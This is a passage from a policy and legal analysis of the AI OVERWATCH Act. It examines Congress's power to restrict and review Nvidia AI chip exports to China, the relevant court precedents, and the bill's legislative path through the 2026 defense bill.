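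Some consultation could still develop. BIS would have to defend its certifications to the committees anyway, so it might prefer to hear objections before putting a doubtful claim in writing. A public dispute over a named Chinese company could also be inconvenient during trade talks with Beijing. Nvidia would want to know early whether a sale was likely to meet objections, since it would have to keep the chips ready while it waited. Congress also writes a new defense bill every year, so an administration that treated the committees with contempt would risk a complete ban in the next one.

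These pressures would influence the choice of buyer more than the policy of selling. A committee chair might persuade BIS to drop a company with links to the police, or to license 5,000 chips instead of 10,000. Khawam's account of arms sales makes a convincing case for such bargaining, but the bargaining depends on both sides accepting that some sales should go ahead. Several of the lawmakers who would receive the notices do not accept that for the H200.

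## Whether Congress can constrain the president on chip exports

Congress almost certainly has the constitutional power to ban exports of AI chips to China and to make the Commerce Department wait before licensing any exports the law allows. Enforcing such a law against an unwilling president would be harder, because very few people could challenge an illegal license in court.

### Where the power over exports comes from

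Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations," and no clause gives the president a separate power over exports. Congress has delegated much of its power by statute because licensing requires many quick decisions about particular goods and buyers. Khawam counts four comprehensive laws on dual-use exports since 1949, the latest being ECRA.

How presidents acted when those laws lapsed also suggests that the power belongs to Congress. The statute before ECRA expired in 2001, and Congress did not replace it until 2018. In the meantime, presidents declared a national emergency and controlled exports under another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, rather than claiming that they could do so on their own authority.

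Trump's H200 policy also depends on ECRA. An export license only lifts a restriction that exists by statute, so a president who grants one is using power that came from Congress.

### The argument for presidential control

Opponents say the bill intrudes on the president's conduct of foreign affairs. Khawam reports that David Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post describing the bill as an assault on presidential authority. A White House lawyer could make a serious argument from that complaint.

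The Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives him the leading role in diplomacy. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations. Chips have become part of the negotiations between Trump and Xi, and a ban on Blackwell sales would take away something Trump could offer. The decision to trust a particular buyer may also depend on secret intelligence that Congress lacks.

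The Supreme Court has even let a president disobey a foreign affairs statute. In 2002, Congress required the State Department to list "Israel" as the birthplace on the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem who requested it. Presidents refused to comply because the United States did not then recognize any country's sovereignty over the city. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court held that only the president can recognize foreign governments and their territory.

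The lawyer could also object specifically to Congress blocking individual sales. Congress makes general rules and the executive applies them, so a resolution that stops 10,000 H200s from going to one named company looks like Congress doing the executive's job.

### How Youngstown answers it

The usual test comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that the army needed the steel. The Court ruled 6 to 3 against the seizure because no statute allowed it and Congress had earlier declined to give presidents that power.

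Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done:

- With authorization from Congress, the president's power is greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the result is uncertain.
- Against the will of Congress, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb." The president can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

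Licensing an H200 today belongs in the first group, because ECRA authorizes it. Licensing a Blackwell chip would fall into the last group if the bill became law. The president would then have to show that Congress cannot regulate the export of computer chips, which is very hard to reconcile with the text of Article I.

*Curtiss-Wright*, the leading case on presidential power in foreign affairs, gives the president little help. The company had conspired to sell machine guns to Bolivia after President Roosevelt banned such sales, but Roosevelt had imposed the ban under a resolution that Congress passed. The case therefore concerned an export control that Congress had authorized, as Justice Jackson pointed out in *Youngstown*.

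*Zivotofsky* is a better case for the president, but a narrow one. The Court held only that the Constitution gives the president alone the power to recognize foreign governments, and it said that the executive is still subject to the ordinary checks of Congress in foreign affairs. Under the bill, Trump could still discuss Blackwell chips with Xi but would need Congress to change the law before delivering any. Presidents already face that limit when they negotiate treaties, which need the Senate's consent.

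The objection to blocking a single sale is also fairly weak. In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), the Court upheld a law that helped victims of terrorism collect assets of Iran's central bank, even though the law applied to a single lawsuit, identified by docket number. Congress can act on a single transaction as long as it does so by passing a law.

### Chadha and the 30-day wait

*INS v. Chadha* (1983) limits how Congress can block a sale. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge let him remain in the United States. The House then overruled the judge, using a provision that let either chamber do so alone. The Supreme Court struck down the provision, holding that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

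Until then, the AECA had let Congress block arms sales by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but the president never receives. Congress switched to joint resolutions in 1986. Mast's amendment does the same, blocking a license only if Congress "enacts" a joint resolution. The Senate bill has no such clause, so opponents have even less basis for challenging it under *Chadha*.

The 30-day wait is a separate issue because it delays a license without any vote. The Court had already accepted laws that require the executive to report to Congress and wait, and in *Chadha* it distinguished them from the legislative veto.

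The reasoning in *Chadha* supports the bill better than Khawam's observation that courts have never struck down the AECA's procedure. No resolution has ever blocked a sale, so presidents have had little reason to challenge the procedure in court.

### What a signing statement could do

When signing a bill, a president can issue a written signing statement to call some provisions unconstitutional or explain how the executive branch will interpret them. The statement does not change the law, and courts give it little weight. But the president can use it to tell officials how to apply the law, which matters more when courts are unlikely to review their decisions.

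Presidents often do this with defense bills. Trump's statement on the fiscal 2019 act, which contained ECRA, objected to about 50 provisions.

The Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017 is the closest guide to what might happen with chips. Congress passed it by 98 to 2 in the Senate and 419 to 3 in the House, partly to stop Trump from easing sanctions on Russia. The act required him to notify Congress and wait 30 days before easing them, or 60 days if he sent the notice between July 10 and September 7. The chip bill uses the same summer dates.

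The sanctions law also extended the wait if Congress passed a resolution of disapproval. The president could not act for 12 days after passage, or for 10 days after a veto. Trump signed the law but objected that these extensions violated *Chadha*, because Congress could prolong the ban on presidential action without passing a law. He still said the administration expected to honor the waiting periods.

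In December 2018, the Trump administration told Congress that it planned to lift sanctions on the aluminum producer Rusal and two related companies. The House voted 362 to 53 to keep the sanctions. In the Senate, 57 members voted to advance a resolution to keep them, three short of the 60 needed, and the sanctions ended in January 2019.

A similar extension would keep a president from running out the chip bill's 30 days with a late veto. But it would also invite the objection Trump made in 2017, which the bill's fixed waiting period avoids.

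If Trump issues a signing statement with the chip bill, he is likely to object to the requirement to send Congress the analysis behind each certification. Some of that analysis would rest on intelligence, and presidents of both parties have claimed a constitutional right to control secret information. The claim has some support in Supreme Court opinions. But Congress has required classified reports for decades, and the two branches usually settle such disputes by limiting who may read the reports.

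### Earlier bans and transfers

Khawam cites two precedents for the bill's ban on stronger chips. Section 40 of the AECA prohibits weapons exports to countries that the secretary of state has designated as sponsors of terrorism. The president can waive this prohibition for a transaction that is "essential to the national security interests of the United States," after notifying Congress.

Congress can forbid a whole category of exports to a group of countries, but the executive decides which countries are on the list of state sponsors of terrorism and can use removal as a bargaining tool. In December 2020, the first Trump administration took Sudan off the list after Sudan agreed to compensate victims of terrorism and to normalize relations with Israel. The chip bill names China itself and has no waiver, so a president could not make the same kind of deal with Blackwell chips.

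The other precedent is the defense authorization act for fiscal 1999. In 1996, President Clinton had moved the licensing of commercial communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which was generally friendlier to exporters. Congress then learned that American companies investigating failed satellite launches might have helped China improve its rockets. It used the act to reclassify commercial satellites as "defense articles," which returned their licensing to the State Department. Clinton opposed the change but signed the act and carried it out.

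The politics closely resembled those of the chip bill. A president had loosened controls on a technology with civilian and military uses, members of Congress feared that China's military would benefit, and they reversed the decision through the annual defense bill. But the legal change was milder, because the State Department could still license a satellite for launch in China.

Another part of the 1999 act is more like the chip bill's certifications. At least 15 days before missile equipment or technology is exported to China, the president must certify that the export will not harm the American space launch industry or measurably improve China's missile and launch capabilities. Presidents have since signed many such certifications for civilian goods whose components could also be used in missiles. A requirement like this can work as a routine check for years without stopping trade.

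The F-22 fighter jet is a better guide than either precedent to how a ban without a waiver would fare. Since the late 1990s, Congress has used the yearly defense spending bills to bar the government from approving F-22 sales to any other country. Japan wanted to buy the aircraft, but no administration sold it any.

| Measure | What it restricts | Who chose the countries | The president's way around it |
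|---|---|---|---|
| AECA, section 40 | Weapons | Secretary of state | Waive the ban or remove a country from the list |
| Fiscal 1999 defense act | Satellites, by moving them to State | The act imposed no country ban | License the satellite through State |
| F-22 provision | One fighter jet | Congress, for all foreign countries | None |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, texts of April and June | Restricted chips | Congress, though the secretary of state can add some | None |

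The government owned and paid for the F-22 program, whereas Nvidia develops its own chips and sells them mainly to private customers. The chip ban therefore interferes more with ordinary trade, but it is no less constitutional, because Congress's power over foreign commerce covers private exports.

Congress can be slow to undo such decisions. It did not let presidents move most commercial satellites back to Commerce Department control until a defense act signed in January 2013, and it still kept a ban on exporting them to China, which the president could waive.

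### What the executive could still do

The bill limits the president's power to permit exports but hardly limits the power to refuse them. BIS could reject every H200 application, add new conditions to the licenses it grants, or tighten its general rules, as it did in November 2026 for overseas data centers. A president negotiating with Beijing could therefore still threaten to cut off H200s but could not promise Blackwell chips.

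The executive could also drop a proposed sale once it learned that Congress objected. Khawam would rather extend this option to the strongest chips than ban them outright. A less cooperative administration could use withdrawal as a tactic. If opponents had almost passed a resolution against selling 10,000 H200s to one company, BIS could withdraw the notice and send a new one for 9,000, and Congress might have to start again.

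If the head of BIS refused to sign a certification, the president could dismiss them, and an acting successor could certify the sale on thin evidence. The dismissal would be public and would probably lead to hearings, so this would work better for one important sale than as a routine practice.

BIS would also be the first to interpret the bill's terms. It would decide, for instance, whether a powerful workstation card is "designed or marketed for use in a data center." Courts have not been required to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute since 2024, but they could review BIS's reading only if someone were able to bring a case.

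### Who could sue

ECRA exempts BIS's licensing work from court review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. The exemption would also cover the chip bill, and neither the Senate bill nor Mast's amendment creates a new right to sue.

A company can still argue that BIS acted entirely outside its legal powers, but courts rarely agree. After BIS put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on a trade blacklist in 2020 over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang, the company argued that ECRA did not allow blacklisting for human rights abuses. In 2022, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that BIS had violated a clear and specific command in the statute.

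The bill would create several such commands, so some violations would be much easier to prove than others:

| What BIS does | What the texts of April and June require | Case that BIS broke a clear command |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses a Blackwell chip for Alibaba | Denial of every such license | Strong |
| Licenses an H200 sale after 20 days | A wait of at least 30 days | Strong |
| Licenses an H200 sale without certifying it | Certifications before approval | Strong |
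| Certifies an H200 sale on thin evidence | Certifications with supporting analysis | Weak |

Even someone with a strong case needs standing to sue, which means a concrete injury that the violation caused and a court can remedy. Most lawsuits over an illegal sale would probably fail this requirement, since the exporter and the buyer both want the sale to go ahead.

An American cloud company could claim that the sale delayed its own order. It would have to show that it would otherwise have received those particular chips, or the memory in them, and Nvidia holds most of the evidence. An American AI developer might have a better claim. Federal courts in Washington often accept that a business is injured when an agency illegally lifts a restriction on a direct competitor. A developer that competes with Alibaba's models for customers could try that argument, though a judge might find the link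 between one chip shipment and its lost sales too speculative.

Members of Congress could not easily sue either. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by six members against a law that let the president cancel individual spending items, because the law had not injured them personally. A whole chamber may have a stronger claim. In 2020, an appeals court let the House sue over Trump's use of military money for a border wall, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside after President Biden stopped the construction. If BIS issued a license without notifying Congress, a chamber could argue that it had been denied information the law entitled it to, but a majority would first have to vote to sue.

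Companies that lost a sale because of the bill would have standing to sue, but their legal arguments would be weak. Nvidia could challenge the cancellation of its existing licenses, but courts generally treat an export license as a permission that the government can withdraw, not as property. A Chinese company named in a blocking resolution might argue that Congress was punishing it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The Russian software company Kaspersky made that argument in 2018 against a law that barred federal agencies from using its products. The appeals court rejected it, holding that Congress was protecting government computers, not punishing the company.

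### If a president ignored the ban

The TikTok law shows that a president can disregard a statute about Chinese technology for a long time. In 2024, Congress required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Days later, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he later extended the order several times. The attorney general assured technology companies that they would face no liability, citing the president's powers over national security and foreign affairs. No court forced the administration to enforce the law.

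Officials would have to act to disregard the chip ban, whereas with TikTok they only had to refrain from fining companies that kept the app running. For Nvidia to send Blackwell chips to China, BIS would have to issue a license that the statute required it to refuse, or the government would have to tell the company to ship without one.

Nvidia would also have to consider the risk of prosecution under the next administration. A willful violation of ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges. They could bring charges over a June 2027 shipment until June 2032, more than three years after Trump's term ends. Nvidia's reliance on a government license could be a good defense, and Trump could pardon the people involved. But a large public company has little reason to take that risk while it can sell every Blackwell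 chip it makes outside China. Nvidia's caution may therefore do more than any lawsuit to keep the ban effective.

The same caution would do little to stop an H200 sale that rested on a weak certification, because Nvidia would have a license that looked valid and no duty to check the government's statements to Congress.

### What Congress could do without a court

Congress can demand explanations from officials, but the dispute over Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's testimony shows how much effort that takes. In mid-November 2026, Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee about possible chip smuggling. On December 1, Republican Senator John Kennedy said that Lutnick had backed out and that he would vote to subpoena him (Hanson, 2026, *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*). Kennedy said there was an "appearance" that Commerce was not enforcing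 the export controls, but he has not presented specific evidence that it knowingly let chips through.

Lutnick committed to a new date, December 17, after repeated negotiations with the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, and after the White House got involved. Lotz and Pantazi (2026) report in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* that the committee still voted on December 3 to let Scott issue a subpoena without further approval. Thom Tillis, a Republican, had pushed for the motion, and no one audibly opposed it. The threat of a subpoena probably helped, because a voluntary promise had already failed once.

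Lawmakers can also learn things from testimony that a certification would leave out. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified that Commerce let him help shape export control rules before it issued them. According to Kim, Teter also said he had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. If Kim's account is right, lawmakers have good reason to ask who else helped write the analysis behind a license.

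Subpoenas are much weaker if the president tells an official to resist. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute for contempt of Congress, and it does not prosecute officials who withhold information on the president's orders. The statute that lets the Senate enforce its subpoenas in court exempts executive officials who refuse on those grounds. The House has sued without such a statute, but its cases have moved slowly. It sued Attorney General Eric Holder in 2012 for documents about a failed gun-smuggling investigation, and the parties did not settle until 2019.

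Congress controls money more directly. It could copy the F-22 provision and forbid Commerce to spend any funds on approving licenses for restricted chips. Officials who knowingly spend money against such a ban can lose their jobs and, in principle, face prosecution. Unlike the chip bill, this would give licensing staff a personal reason to refuse an illegal order. But spending bans usually last a year, so Congress would have to keep renewing this one.

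A single senator can also considerably slow the confirmation of the president's nominees for posts at Commerce, so delay is one of the few forms of pressure that does not need a majority. Delay would matter most if a president had dismissed the head of BIS for refusing to certify a sale and wanted the Senate to confirm a replacement.

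## The bill's path from committee to the defense bill

### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025, Congress came close to passing a milder limit on chip sales to China. The GAIN AI Act, led by Republican Senator Jim Banks, would have required chip companies to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before exporting them to China. The bill had supporters in both parties, and the Senate passed it as part of its version of the fiscal year 2026 defense bill.

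Nvidia lobbied against the measure with the White House's backing, according to *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters at the Capitol that the measure would hurt the United States.

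Negotiators dropped it from the final text. The Senate voted 77 to 20 on December 17, 2025, to pass the defense bill without it, and President Trump signed the defense bill the next day, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025).

The January rule kept part of the idea by requiring Nvidia to certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. Senator Jim Banks says the rule incorporated the "core principles" of his bill. But the rule relies on Nvidia's own certification, and BIS can drop the requirement at any time, so Banks still had a reason to want a law.

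### Mast's bill and its first supporters

Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 18, 2025, the day Trump signed the defense bill and ten days after he announced the H200 sales. OVERWATCH is an acronym for a longer name about overseeing exports and keeping high-risk buyers from getting technology that can be turned into weapons.

*H.R. 6875* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) lists John Moolenaar, Rick Crawford, Bill Huizenga, Young Kim, Keith Self and Darin LaHood as its six original cosponsors. All were Republicans, and each chaired a committee or subcommittee. Moolenaar led the select committee on China and Crawford the intelligence committee. Their support made it hard to dismiss the bill as a Democratic attack on Trump.

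In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), Mast argued that Congress should oversee sales of advanced AI chips to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales." He later told the committee that he would have no business interfering if the chips were only for video games, but that they concerned "the future of military warfare."

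The bill's supporters included Oren Cass's think tank American Compass, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and Microsoft. Microsoft buys large numbers of Nvidia's chips and runs data centers around the world, so it could gain from the bill's license exemption for trusted American companies.

Huang publicly opposed the bill in early January. "One source in the government to enforce laws I think is plenty," he said, meaning the Commerce Department. Punchbowl News first reported the remark.

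### Sacks and the matching posts

The bill attracted little public attention until January 15, 2026, when about a dozen conservative accounts on X began attacking it. They included those of Laura Loomer, an activist with 1.8 million followers, and Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager. Together the accounts had about 9.2 million followers, a total that counts people more than once if they followed several of the accounts.

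Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* compared the posts. Model Republic is a newsletter from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies and says it takes no position on the bill. It found these overlaps:

| Shared wording or theme | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Winning, losing or dominating the "AI race" | 8 |
| The bill would "strip" Trump of power | 7 |
| It would hand control to Congress or Democrats | 5 |
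| Trump's authority as commander in chief | 4 |
| A "veto" for Congress or Democrats | 4 |
| Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader | 3 |
| "Never Trumpers" and former Obama or Biden staff | 3 |
| "Democrats and their Deep State partners" | 2 |
| "AI" typed with a lowercase L in place of the capital I | 2 |

Several of the claims were false. Some posts blamed Democrats for the bill, although every sponsor at the time was a Republican. Loomer warned that a Democratic House could "greenlight" chip sales to China, but the bill would only let Congress block sales that the administration wanted to approve.

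On January 15, David Sacks endorsed one of these posts with the word "Correct." The post said that the bill would weaken Trump's position against China and that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were orchestrating it. Model Republic acknowledges that Sacks may have meant to endorse only the point about presidential power. Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell H200s to China, but "I advise the opposite."

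Two days later, Mast accused Huang and his "paid minions" of fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation (2026). He also mocked the influencers for copying Nvidia's talking points so closely that they repeated a spelling error.

Nobody has proved that anyone paid for the posts. Model Republic suspects Influenceable, a public relations firm that pays conservative influencers, because several of the accounts had promoted films or defended politicians in campaigns linked to the firm. In a follow-up, *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, Johnston reports that one participant, Gentry Gevers, was a recruiter for Influenceable. He says this is still "not a smoking gun," since the same people may work for several firms or post without pay. He also found a similar burst of posts in February against a Florida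 bill on data centers, which involved one of the same accounts.

The typing error is good evidence that at least two of the posts came from a common text, because people rarely make it unless they are copying, but it does not show who wrote that text. The case against Nvidia rests mainly on motive, since the company had the most to gain if the bill failed. Nvidia and Influenceable did not answer Model Republic's questions. Loomer has strongly denied taking money for her posts.

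The posts did little to stop the bill in committee, where supporters used them as an argument in its favor. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, said that influencers working for foreign governments and corporate lobbyists had spread "immense amounts of lies and half-truths," according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*. Like Model Republic, Davidson could not show who had paid the influencers. In a fact sheet sent to the committee's Republicans before the vote, ARI answered the attacks and argued that the bill would support Trump's own AI plan by speeding up exports to allies.

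### The committee vote

Mast still needed Democratic votes to pass the bill by a wide margin. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, had introduced a stricter bill in December that would ban H200 sales to China altogether, but the committee had not taken it up.

The two sides settled on a ban on Blackwell chips. Mast put it into a new version of his bill, which the committee adopted without objection. Meeks said the ban would last at least two years. He wished the bill also prohibited H200 sales, but said it would delay them and let Congress review them, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026) also credits the ban with winning Democratic support.

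The ban did Mast little harm among Republicans because Trump was already refusing to sell Blackwell chips to China. Mast could present it as support for the president's policy, while Democrats could tell their voters that they had stopped Trump or a future president from changing course. Mast also said the new version drew partly on "technical assistance" from the administration. This did not amount to an endorsement, since federal agencies often help lawmakers draft even bills they oppose.

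The parties agreed less about the H200. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed a nonbinding statement that selling the chip to China endangered national security, but the committee rejected it along party lines. Mast said the statement would disregard the security conditions the bill placed on sales. Most of the committee's Republicans were willing to give Congress a say in Trump's H200 sales, but not to declare that he had been wrong to allow them.

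On January 21, 2026, the committee approved the bill 42 to 2. Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, both Republicans, voted no and did not explain their votes at the meeting. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted "present," which counts neither for nor against.

Issa said that "Congress is not a good regulator" and wanted Mast to revise the bill with the administration. He worried that a review at the end of the licensing process could delay chip production, and suggested moving the review to the beginning.

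That would give Congress more time but also give the committees many more cases to study, including applications that Commerce would later refuse. By May, BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies had applied to sell to China.

The committee vote did not guarantee a vote in the full House. Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who controls the floor schedule, had not taken a position. If House leaders did not want to make their members choose between Mast and the White House, they could leave the bill off the schedule. Adding it to the annual defense bill was a way around that.

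### Into the Senate's defense bill

Banks, a Republican, introduced the Senate version, S. 4456, on April 30 with five cosponsors. The Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists them as Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts and Democrats Elizabeth Warren, Catherine Cortez Masto and Jeanne Shaheen.

Their worries differed. Cortez Masto compared the damage AI could do in the wrong hands to that of conventional weapons. Warren feared that China would copy American technology and put American companies out of business, a concern that would apply even if China's military never used an H200.

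Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, did not sponsor the bill. His committee handles export controls, and negotiators on the defense bill normally seek the consent of the committees whose subjects it covers. Scott could therefore have held up the measure for months without voting against it.

In July, senior senators included the bill in the manager's amendment to their defense bill, along with two other chip bills, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. A manager's amendment is a package of changes assembled by the senators in charge of the legislation. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news article that Senator Jim Banks reposted, described this as a sign of broad support among Senate leaders. It also reported significant opposition in the technology industry to all three bills. The administration had not publicly stated its views on the bills, according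 to the article, so Sacks's post in January had evidently not settled its position.

Banks announced on July 14 that he had "secured" the bill's inclusion, but the Senate failed that day to get the 60 votes needed to begin debate on the defense bill. Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the defense bill's cost, not to the chip provisions.

Beijing soon denounced the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The criticism was unlikely to lose the sponsors any votes in Congress.

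### Mast's amendment in the House

Mast kept promoting his bill, including at a Hudson Institute event in June, and that month he proposed it as an amendment to the House's defense bill. Proposing an amendment does not guarantee a vote, because the House Rules Committee chooses which amendments members may debate.

It is unclear whether the House adopted Mast's amendment. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, while only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a Senate version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

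Adoption would have helped Mast but was not essential. The leaders of the two chambers and their committees negotiate the final defense bill, so their agreement mattered more than anything that had happened on either floor. They can include a measure that one or both chambers never considered, and they can drop one that a chamber has passed, as they did with the GAIN AI Act.

### Lobbying in the fall

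Nvidia and AMD tried to repeat the success of 2025. In September they lobbied the Trump administration to get the chip provisions removed from the defense bill or softened, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). They had good reason to lobby the White House, because it could press Republican leaders during the final negotiations.

Warren accused Nvidia of putting profit ahead of national security and asked Trump to confirm that Huang would not join the negotiations with China. On September 23, as Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping, Warren held a news conference on the talks with Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Senator Andy Kim. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes this as part of a Democratic effort to press Trump on export controls. The chip bill's sponsors had reason to watch the meeting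 because Trump had previously treated chips as something he could offer Beijing.

Opponents also objected to using the defense bill for this purpose. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Todd Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, called on Congress to pass the defense bill without chip controls that he thought would harm the American industry. His complaint about industry deserves an answer on its merits, but Congress has attached export controls to a defense bill before, when it passed ECRA.

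On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further restrictions were needed on sales of older Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The Treasury had just helped direct the November rule on remote access, so Bessent did not oppose all tighter controls. His remark was compatible with a ban on Blackwell chips but conflicted with the bill's extra conditions on H200s.

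### The November scandal

Nvidia's political position had worsened by then. Huang resigned in November after admitting to extramarital affairs, including the one with Megaspeed's former head. He returned as chief executive after 11 days, with Trump's help.

Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes a growing bipartisan backlash against Nvidia in Congress, where many Republicans were signaling support for tighter export controls. By early December, senators from both parties were publicly questioning Huang and preparing to subpoena the commerce secretary.

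Public opinion gave them little reason to hold back. A Ronald Reagan Institute survey published on December 3 found that 57 percent of respondents supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced American AI chips and 36 percent opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The question did not mention the H200, so the result is better evidence of support for the Blackwell ban than for the rest of the bill.

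Huang also sounded more favorable to controls. At the Senate hearing on December 3, he said American companies should get the most advanced chips. Banks asked how he could support the idea behind the GAIN AI Act after Nvidia had spent millions fighting it. Huang said he did not remember calling the bill harmful and did not know its details. He endorsed priority for American buyers, which the January rule already required, but did not endorse a role for Congress in licensing.

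Three days earlier, Nvidia had made a more concrete concession, saying it would require specialized cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. That argument became harder to make once Nvidia was requiring some of its customers to use such software.

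The scandal came months after the 42-2 vote in January and the bill's inclusion in the Senate package in July, so it cannot explain either. It probably helped most in the final negotiations, where the GAIN AI Act had failed a year earlier. At that time, Nvidia was a successful company with a well-liked chief executive and White House support. After the scandal, Republicans who sided with Nvidia risked having to defend Huang as well. But no prominent lawmaker appears to have said that the scandal changed their vote, and leaders might have accepted the bill without it.

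### Scott's approval and the companion bills

Scott signaled his support for the chip measures for the first time on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Politico called this a "significant endorsement," according to Political Wire. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. The newspaper's sources said the bills had undergone only minor changes.

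This account seems to come from a Bloomberg report based on people who asked not to be named because the talks were private. Faisal gives nearly the same details and credits Bloomberg for the expected timing of the defense bill's release, so the two articles should not count as independent confirmation of the agreement. But Politico's report supports the part about Scott.

The AI OVERWATCH Act is one of several bills that deal with different ways for China to get computing power:

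- The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China, and would have the United States impose controls of its own if they did not agree.
- The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill that the House has passed, would let BIS require licenses when Chinese companies use controlled chips over the internet.

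The AI OVERWATCH Act now has its own language on remote access, so part of what the Remote Access Security Act is meant to do could become law even if that bill does not pass.

The equipment makers won some changes to the MATCH Act. The original text would have barred the Dutch company ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, which ASML expects to supply about 20 percent of its revenue this year. The revised text would let ASML apply for US permission instead, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with US controls. Nvidia does not appear to have won a comparable concession on the AI OVERWATCH Act since July, when senators cut the two-year period to 18 months.

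### What remains before enactment

As of December 5, 2026, congressional leaders had not released the text of the defense bill but expected to within days. Until then, they could still change or remove the chip provisions. Al-Eqtisadiah notes that the White House often presses for final changes at this stage.

Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell or the newer Vera Rubin chips, so he agrees with the sponsors on the ban, but not necessarily on the rest of the bill. Its limits on H200 sales would constrain a policy he announced himself, and Bessent's remark suggests that the administration would object to those limits first. If the White House seeks a compromise, it could accept the Blackwell ban and ask negotiators to weaken the certifications or the 30-day review.

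Once leaders release the text, both chambers must pass it in identical form. Members usually vote on the negotiated bill as a whole, so anyone who wanted to remove the chip provisions would probably have to vote against the entire defense bill, which few lawmakers are likely to do over chips alone. An unrelated dispute is a greater danger to the bill. In July, Democrats held up the Senate's version over the Iran war and its cost. The Senate will probably need 60 votes to end debate on the final bill too.

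Trump could then sign or veto the bill. He vetoed a defense bill in December 2020 over unrelated issues, including legal protections for social media companies, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021. The final fiscal 2026 defense bill passed the Senate with well over two thirds of the vote, and a similar margin this year would make a veto hard to sustain.

Trump could also block the defense bill by not signing it if it reached him after December 22. His ten days to act would then run past January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends, and Congress would have no chance to override him.

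H.R. 6875 and S. 4456 will also expire on January 3 if Congress has not passed them. If the defense bill failed or lost its chip provisions, Mast and Banks would have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress and start over in committee.
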